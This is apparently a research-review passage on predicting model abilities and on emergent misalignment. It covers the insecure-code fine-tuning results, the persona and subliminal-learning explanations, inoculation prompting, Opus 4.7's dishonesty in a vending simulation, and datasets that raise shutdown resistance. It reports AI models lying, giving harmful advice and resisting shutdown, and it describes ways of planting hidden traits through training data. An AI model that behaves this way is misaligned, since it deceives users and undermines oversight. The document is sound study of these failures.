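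Besides chance, success depended on a minimum model size. No model with too few layers learned to add the longer numbers, however wide it was. But this minimum was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded. The two groups remained even when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

For a more realistic test, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the top weights with random ones, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. With 10% MMLU questions, one group of copies stayed near zero while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The larger model did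 so consistently with 10% MMLU questions.

In this experiment, chance mostly determined whether a model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability. The 80 copies also shared most of their pre-trained weights, so their differences are weak evidence of how much 80 full pre-training runs would differ. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that equal loss means equal capability, since two runs on the same data may differ on a particular task even if their overall loss is almost the same.

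### Predicting one ability from another

Developers can also estimate an ability from a model's work on other tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) did this for benchmarks that had become too easy. The researchers collected newer models' correct solutions to problems that the best earlier models had all solved. A judge model compared two solutions at a time and picked which came from the more capable model. The researchers then used models of known ability to convert these judgments into predicted performance on harder problems.

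The squared error averaged 0.26 over four domains, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as capable as the average earlier one. The next step was to try to predict ability in one domain from solutions in another.

| Solutions from | Ability predicted | Squared error | Error using the domain's own solutions | Error when assuming average ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding or security | Mathematics | 0.08–0.31 | 0.42 | 1.32 |
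| Coding or security | Science | 0.08–0.31 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 2.52 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Science | Coding | 1.59 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| Mathematics | Security | 1.16 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| Science | Security | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1.39 |

Coding and security solutions predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as mathematics and science solutions did. The range of 0.08 to 0.31 covers all four predictions from coding or security. Predictions from mathematics and science to coding and security were not significantly better than assuming average ability.

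One possible reason is that coding and security problems require a long series of decisions and tool calls, which gives the judge more to compare. A correct solution to an easy science question may be only a few lines long. It may also be that models good at long practical tasks are usually good at mathematics, but not the reverse.

This asymmetry doesn't mean that training on code improves mathematics, because the study compared finished models and did not vary their training. Coding ability can be good evidence of mathematical ability even if both come from a third cause, such as a larger model or more reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues did vary the training, and found that training on mathematics improved programming more clearly than training on code improved mathematics.

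The method also failed when training changed. In early 2025, judges calibrated on older models badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first models trained to reason at length. The squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same period. Judges can also prefer a solution for its fuller derivation and miss a mistake in that derivation, as they did in one published example.

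Some losses of ability are easier to predict than gains. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in several ways, including pruning and rounding their weights, which developers do to make models smaller. The models failed at tasks with short answers in much the same order each time. After measuring a compressed model on four tasks, Wang and Bagci could predict its accuracy on twelve others with a typical error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when they assumed an equal decline on every task. The order did not hold reliably for tasks with long answers, such as programs. Researchers can measure the abilities of an intact model before compressing it, but they have no such starting point when forecasting the abilities of a larger model.

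### What better methods could remove

Measurement is the easiest cause of unpredictability to fix. Researchers can record the probability of every token, track the probabilities of wrong answer options, use more test questions and train models at more closely spaced sizes. This would turn many apparent jumps into curves that researchers could extrapolate. Users would still experience a sudden improvement when complete answers became reliable, but developers could predict it.

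A developer who plans to change the pre-training mixture can partly account for the shift in data by training small models on the new mixture instead of reusing an old curve. The same can be done for post-training. This takes more compute, and it works only if the change affects small and large models alike. Some changes may not, since in the 2022 results, instruction fine-tuning made small models worse and large ones better.

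Thresholds are harder to deal with. If no model below a certain size can learn a task, the smaller models all score zero, and their scores don't show where the threshold is. Training models at closely spaced sizes would locate it only once one of them was large enough to cross it. Probes and token probabilities might give earlier warning when the ability develops gradually inside the model, but they would help less with a change as abrupt as the ones in attention heads.

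Repeating small runs with many seeds would show how much chance matters and let developers estimate a probability instead of making a single guess, but the result of any one run would still depend on chance. A company that can afford only one large run might know that an ability has a 70% probability of appearing and still have to train the model to find out whether it does. Larger models succeeded more consistently in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so this uncertainty should be greatest for abilities that a model can only just learn.

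Even perfect forecasts for known tasks would miss abilities that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers probably didn't know everything existing models could do with the right prompt. Broader tests and automated searches can uncover some of these abilities, especially once people can experiment with the model. But forecasting a score requires choosing a task first, and users of a general model will keep thinking of tasks that its developers did not.

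## How narrow training changes a model's general behaviour

Training can change a model's dispositions as well as its capabilities. A capability is what a model can do when prompted properly, while a disposition is what it tends to do across many situations, such as telling the truth or flattering users. A test of capabilities may miss a change in disposition entirely.

Lost knowledge and changed behaviour are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on wrong medical advice, and it now tells people with chest pain to sleep it off. The model may have lost medical knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge and give bad advice anyway. One test is to elicit the knowledge in another way, for example by asking the model to evaluate the advice it just gave. If it rates the advice as dangerous, its behaviour has changed but its knowledge is intact. If it rates the advice as sound,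 the result is harder to interpret, because the changed behaviour may extend to its evaluations.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on harmful answers on a single subject, such as medicine, and the models then gave harmful answers on many other subjects. Further training on sound answers of almost any kind nearly eliminated this behaviour. Sound answers about sport or finance can't have retaught a model medicine, so the model had probably kept most of its knowledge through the harmful training.

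Fine-tuning can worsen a model's behaviour and reduce its capability at the same time. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following alongside bad behaviour in eight fine-tuned models. Ministral-3-14B, whose behaviour worsened most, also lost 6.7 percentage points of capability, so lost ability may explain part of the change in its behaviour. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability, and its behaviour worsened less than half as much.

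### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or dishonest behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

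The behaviour was inconsistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the often-quoted 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley's group selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Two control datasets helped to identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it stayed aligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material gives an innocent reason for the insecure code, while an unrequested and undisclosed security hole suggests malice.

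Training data other than code can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight caused more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

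Wang and colleagues also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so a loss of learned refusals can't be the whole explanation. It also appeared under reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about how the model should behave in general, which suggests that the broad change was already easy to reach.

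### Bird names, biographies and owls

Harmless training examples can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

Other datasets change who the model appears to be. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When a later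 question asked for the same format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, although no single answer in the training data would have looked dangerous to a reviewer.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

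The gradient account of transfer explains why the shared base matters. Let the teacher's weights be the student's starting weights plus a small change $\Delta$ that includes the preference for owls. Let $J$ be how strongly each weight affects the model's output on a number prompt. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J \cdot \Delta$, and a training step that narrows this gap changes the student's weights by

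$$\eta\,(J \cdot \Delta)\,J$$

The dot product of this step with $\Delta$ is $\eta\,(J \cdot \Delta)^2$, which is never negative, so copying the teacher on any prompt tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights. For example, if $\Delta = (0.3, 0.1)$ and $J = (1, 2)$, the gap is 0.5 and both of the student's weights rise. If raising the first weight also makes the word "owl" more probable, the student becomes more likely to name owls after training only on numbers. In a model with a different base, the weights that affect the numbers may not affect the probability of "owl".

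Instructing the teacher to love owls doesn't change its weights, but Amjith and colleagues cite work showing that the instruction has an effect close to that of adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations. A small change in the student's weights can imitate this effect.

A student may pick up something cruder than its teacher's preference. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students of the teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of the teacher that hated it.

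Subliminal learning can also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text eliminated the effect. However, Askin and colleagues cite other experiments in which the effect survived paraphrasing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites work in which traits disappeared when the instructions before the conversation differed between training and testing.

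Misalignment can pass from one model to another. Askin and colleagues misaligned a teacher model, then used it to train an aligned student on harmless prompts. The misalignment transferred even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token. With the teacher fixed, changing the data changed how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. A developer who checks only the text in a training set would therefore miss part of what the student learns.

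### Characters, directions and ordinary learning

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, explain many of these results with what they call the persona selection model. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the side effects of training on answer $y$ to request $x$, one asks what sort of character would give that answer. Bayes' rule is one way to write this:

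$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than honest start at 1 to 99. If a malicious character would insert a security hole half the time and an honest one 5% of the time, each insecure example multiplies the odds by ten, and after two examples they are about even. If the user instead asks for insecure code to teach a class, and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the odds don't change. The example shows why training on the same code could have different effects depending on the request, although gradient descent does not literally perform this calculation.

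The persona account predicts that the side effects of narrow training will depend on which traits occur together in human writing. Someone who uses nineteenth-century bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century and would say that the United States has 38 states. The account also predicts that training a model on statements about how the Assistant behaves should have a similar effect to training it on examples of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers.

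The persona explanation is less useful for predicting which character a model will adopt. A programmer who adds an unrequested security hole could be malicious, careless or sarcastic. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. A persona explanation can account for either pattern after it has been observed.

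If the account is right, features for these characters should exist before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o's pre-training text. They selected 1,000 of its 2.1 million features that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and added each in turn to the model's activations. The feature they named "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the other features with strong effects responded to sarcasm.

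The toxic persona feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring the feature may therefore give earlier warning than testing the model's answers. But Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for, an advantage that an auditor searching for an unknown side effect would not have.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the result to four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addressed the objection that researchers usually find such features in models that are already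 misaligned. It extracted persona directions before any narrow training and used random directions as a control.

Misalignment could also spread for geometric reasons. If many harmful answers depend on overlapping directions in the activations, training on one kind will change the others, whether or not those directions represent a persona. Independently fine-tuned models end up with nearly the same misalignment direction, according to work cited in the persona-subspace paper. If the geometric explanation is right, misalignment should spread most to prompts whose activations overlap with those of the training prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike where the activations overlapped more. Such results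 can't rule out the persona account, because a persona feature is also a direction.

Alternatively, broad misalignment may arise from ordinary learning from examples alone. Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which every task had two acceptable forms of answer. A small model learned both forms in pre-training, and further training taught it to use form 1 everywhere. When they fine-tuned it to use form 2 for one task on one subject, the switch spread to other subjects and, less strongly, to other tasks. Once a model has learned one rule for all tasks, changing that rule everywhere may be easier than learning an exception. The language contained no people, malice or stories, so the experiment shows that a broad change is possible without a persona, though it doesn't explain the bird names.

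The persona account also fits subliminal learning poorly. Owl lovers have no characteristic way of continuing a list of numbers, and the account doesn't explain why the teacher and student would need the same base model. The cat result is also hard to reconcile with it, because copying a character that hates cats should not make a model love them. Shared weights explain these cases better, so narrow training probably changes general behaviour through more than one mechanism.

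### Inoculation prompting as a test

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed answers in the training data but changes the request so that the answers no longer imply bad character. An early example was the insecure code requested for teaching. Tan and colleagues used a simpler version. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unusual artistic tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment fell from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

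The persona account predicts this, because the added sentence already explains the bad code, so the Assistant's usual character need not change. The sentence's meaning also matters. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment, but a placebo with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

However, inoculation also works on traits that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for the model to learn. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$. If the prompt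 raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.95 to 0.1.

In a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts which more strongly elicited the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing the model from learning it. Both explanations predict this. A prompt that makes bad code more probable also makes that code weaker evidence about the Assistant's character.

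The explanations differ more clearly over what happens when the inoculated model later sees other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave such models harmless instructions. GPT-4.1, inoculated against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" sentence, gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant", though the original model did not. In the Hitler experiment, they inoculated models with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never gave the name Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always gave it when prompted with the training sentence. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

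The results look more like a learned association between misbehaving and having an instruction to be honest, or one of roughly that form, than like the effect of a persona. Under a persona account, such an instruction should make the Assistant more honest. The rates varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt for the Hitler data, misalignment remained only when the wording was very similar to that prompt's.

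Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of hidden effect with other remedies. The table gives rates of misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | up to 8.7% on three sample questions |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
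| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The resemblance could be slight. The poisonous-recipe model answered normally to a user bored on a road trip but sometimes gave misaligned answers to one bored on a fishing trip. The last row also qualifies the original control experiment. Asking for insecure code as teaching material hid some of the misalignment in GPT-4.1 instead of preventing it, but in GPT-4o the misalignment rate was only 0.3% even with the teaching prompt.

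Retraining on good examples can also leave some misalignment behind. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment caused by training on insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat and still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they asked for output formatted as code. A test of only ordinary questions would have missed this remaining misalignment.

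Other evidence favours an explanation based on meaning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks under realistic conditions and became broadly misaligned. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character. It therefore seems that meaning influences which traits change together and that resemblance to the training data influences when they appear. Neither the persona account nor ordinary learning explains all the results.

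### How common the effect is

Emergent misalignment occurs in fewer models than the early examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. They counted a model as affected if the insecure version was significantly more misaligned than the secure one. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both training runs, and three more met it in one. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment.

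The misalignment also tended to appear after the model had learned the task. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had reached 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before misalignment became detectable. Across the seven affected runs, stopping training before that point preserved 93% of the skill on average, and at least 90% in five of them.

Early stopping takes little effort, but a developer has to know what to test for to choose when to stop. "Safe" here means that a benchmark of 240 prompts showed no significant difference, and a less obvious effect could remain. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 worsened only about as much as the version trained on secure code.

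Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), then trained a model on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread readily between subjects but less readily between tasks, although it spread strongly between advice and tutoring. This may be partly because a summary leaves less room for a harmful but coherent answer than a request for advice does. A safety test that varied only the subject would overestimate how evenly misalignment spreads.

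Results also disagree because of how misalignment is measured. Most studies use another language model to judge the answers, and Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. In their own study, they used two judges, counted eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with sound answers. The control models' misalignment rates stayed close to zero, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general had caused the change.

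If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they scored the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A 25-point rise gives 0.5 when it starts from 50% but only 0.26 when it starts from 2%. This is one reason deception, already common in the original models, had the largest shift in nine of the datasets.

By this measure, size did not predict susceptibility. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57, Llama-3.3-70B 0.31 and Qwen3.8-27B almost zero. This conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, but the two studies used different models, datasets and tests. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored low because their method adjusted the attention weights in only a quarter of that model's layers.

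Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the model scores low on the usual misalignment questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

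### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that some of the previous model's training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training of Opus 4.7 "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

The misaligned behaviour appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs found no clear cases of it in Opus 4.8. But the newer model was easier to scam, negotiated worse with other agents, and made less money at both levels of reasoning effort.

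| Final balance | High effort | Maximum effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

The two models differ in more than this training, so the balances don't measure its effect alone. Some of Opus 4.7's profit may also have come from the dishonesty. Lying to a supplier is much closer to business training than praising Nazis is to training on insecure code, so this result is weaker evidence that narrow training changes behaviour in unrelated situations.

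The case also shows how hard it can be to separate capability from disposition. Resisting a scam requires both an ability to recognise lies and a tendency to distrust what other agents say. Negotiating well can involve hiding one's intentions. Training that rewards success at these tasks could strengthen the skills and the dishonesty together, and removing that training could weaken both. Anthropic is now working on training to restore the business skills while keeping the model honest.

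## Forecasting side effects from training data

Anthropic learned that business training had contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty only after training the model. A developer who could reliably forecast such side effects from the data could fix the dataset without first paying for a training run or creating a misaligned model.

A forecaster receives a model $M$, a dataset $D$ and a behaviour $B$. Let $r_B$ be the rate at which a model shows the behaviour, and $M_D$ the model after training on $D$. The forecast is the probability that training raises this rate by more than a threshold $\tau$:

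$$\hat{p} = P\big(r_B(M_D) - r_B(M) > \tau\big)$$

A threshold is necessary because almost any fine-tuning changes behaviour slightly. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets it separately for each model and behaviour by measuring how much fine-tuning on six harmless datasets changed the behaviour's rate. If harmless data raised flattery by up to 2 percentage points, a rise of 1 point would not count but a rise of 10 would.

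AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher $\hat{p}$ to a randomly chosen case where the behaviour rose than to one where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that would be correct if both outcomes were equally common. Ordinary accuracy would mislead because the behaviour rose in only 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time.

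### Ordinary-looking data with surprising side effects

Researchers had found only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects, such as the insecure code and the old bird names. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search and collected 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 examples. The datasets cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and answering as if from the nineteenth century.

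The researchers used three criteria. For elicitation, a small model fine-tuned on the dataset had to show the behaviour clearly more often than before. For naturalness, a judge model picked the dataset in each pair that looked more like real post-training data. For surprisingness, three other models read the dataset and tried to pick its behaviour from the list of eight. The final selection required only elicitation, and the other two criteria were scores. At least one of the three models identified the behaviour in 80% of the datasets, so many of the 6,575 are not very surprising.

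The effects are also often weak. One model, trained on short, sensible answers about houseplants, stripped screws and packing for a trip, gave the year as around 1892, but only 6 of its 81 test answers showed any sign of the behaviour.

To compare people with models, Ye and colleagues chose 64 datasets, eight per behaviour, and asked machine-learning researchers which behaviour each would cause. They had designed the study to accept one answer per dataset, but then found that every dataset caused at least one other behaviour. Accepting any behaviour that a dataset caused as correct raised the score for random guessing from 12.5% to about 50%.

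| Forecaster | Correct, counting any behaviour caused | Correct, counting only the intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 86% | 57% |

The second row is based on the 43 of 64 datasets that made the model resist shutdown more. Someone who predicted more resistance every time, without reading anything, would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained most of its extra credit in the middle column from this answer. Its 57% in the last column is better evidence that it learned something from the data.

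The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the ten initial examples in only 35% of trials, so a more careful audit might do better. Larger models were not reliably better forecasters, and on some kinds of dataset the cheapest of three OpenAI models was the most accurate.

Some of the error is unavoidable. When Ye and colleagues retrained the model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66% met that version's stricter standard for the intended behaviour again. Even a forecaster who understood a dataset perfectly therefore couldn't be certain of its effect, at least when that effect is small.

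### Combining four signals

Chen and colleagues wrote over 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and flattery. Some datasets had a narrow flaw, such as finance answers that hid uncertainty. Others were harmless or combined flawed examples with real chat data. They measured each failure mode by giving the models 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. They tested forecasters on 426 cases that paired the five strongest models with nine datasets, and they excluded those models and datasets from the forecasters' training.

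Frontier models that read the data and gave a probability directly had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 48.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 51.0%. Models forecasting their own behaviour did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.448.

A system that combined four signals reached 0.80:

- **Base rate:** how often the failure mode rose in earlier training runs on other data.
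- **Coherence:** how consistently and deliberately the dataset displays this failure mode, as scored by a model that read a report on the data.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failure modes.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

The system then used logistic regression, which multiplies each signal by a fitted weight and converts the total into a probability:

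$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = -1.97 + 0.96\,x_{\text{base}} + 2.40\,x_{\text{breadth}} - 0.50\,x_{\text{coherence}} - 0.19\,x_{\text{prior}}$$

Each $x$ is the number of standard deviations a signal is above average. If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If breadth and coherence are each one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%, and if the base rate is too, it rises to 71%.

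Breadth has the largest weight, which fits the finding that narrow training often spreads to many kinds of bad behaviour. But breadth and coherence are highly correlated (0.97), and the system did as well without either one. The base rate was the only input whose removal made it perform worse. The negative weight on coherence comes from its correlation with breadth and does not mean that coherent flaws are safer.

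| Signals used | AUROC over all cases | AUROC within one failure mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate only | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |
| All except base rate | 0.655 | not reported |

The last column is more useful for a developer choosing between datasets. The base rate gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, whereas reading the data makes it possible to distinguish a dangerous dataset from a harmless one. When two models are trained on the same data, however, only their prior tendencies differ, and these add little to the forecast. The system therefore mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, and provides much less information about how a particular model will respond.

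When GPT-5.6 Sol received the four signals in its prompt, its AUROC rose to 0.785, but its probabilities were poor. Their average squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the system and 0.173 for assigning 22% to every case.

The system's balanced accuracy was 69.7%. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful, and the system correctly classifies 70% of the harmful cases and 70% of the harmless ones. It would flag 35 harmful cases and 285 harmless ones, so about one warning in nine would be correct. That may be accurate enough to choose which datasets to test further, but not to decide which to reject.

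### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Frontier models beat researchers in one study and barely beat guessing in the other, but the questions were different. Ye and colleagues told forecasters that each dataset had a side effect and asked them to choose it from eight options, about half of which were right on average. Chen and colleagues asked for the probability that a named behaviour would increase in a named model, and usually it did not. A forecaster can know that a dataset is more likely to make a model resist shutdown than advise someone to drive drunk, without knowing whether either behaviour will increase enough to cross a threshold.

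The studies also used different data and thresholds. Ye and colleagues used only datasets that had already changed a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while Chen and colleagues included harmless datasets and models as capable as GPT-4.1. Ye and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original, and later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data could also cause changes large enough to meet their threshold for some behaviours. Chen and colleagues set a threshold that excluded this general drift.

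Across the studies, knowing which behaviours are common helps a lot with forecasting. Always answering "resisting shutdown" would have beaten the researchers, and the base rate alone beat every frontier model that Chen and colleagues prompted directly.

In a shared test, people and models would receive the same datasets, including harmless ones, and give a probability for every behaviour in every model. The test would count a rise in a behaviour only if it exceeded the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, repeat each training run with several random seeds, and judge free-form answers. It would also compare every forecaster with one that used only the base rates. Much of the material for such a test exists, since the later version of Ye and colleagues' collection already uses a stricter threshold, based on 40 models fine-tuned on random samples of ordinary data.

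### Borrowing results from other training runs

A developer can also train a weaker model on the dataset first. When Chen and colleagues showed three frontier models how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, the frontier models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that could make such results more useful. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared there and in other fields. The two rates followed

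$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, rates of 16%, 50% and 84% in the trained field correspond to 10%, 31% and 62% in the other.

For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery. Among the exceptions, one model's slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the others' ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

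The formula needs the rate in the trained field, which is known only after training, but it can still save a developer from testing every other field. Adjusting the learning rate or stopping early is a limited remedy because these changes moved models along the line, reducing the spread mainly by weakening what the models learned. Updating only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers in all ten pairs of fields, but made little difference for flattery.

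### Predictions from activations

Reading a dataset may miss patterns that affect the model but mean nothing to a person, as in subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, looked for such patterns in the model's activations. They ran the untrained model on each training example, averaged the activations at the last token into a vector $\bar{h}$, and added a multiple of it while the model answered test questions:

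$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{h}$$

If the altered model named pandas as its favourite animal more often, they predicted that training would have the same effect. Making this prediction took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning Qwen3-14B. The table gives results for four datasets that promoted something without visibly mentioning it.

| Hidden preference | Rate before training | Predicted rate | Rate after training |
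| --- | --- | --- | --- |
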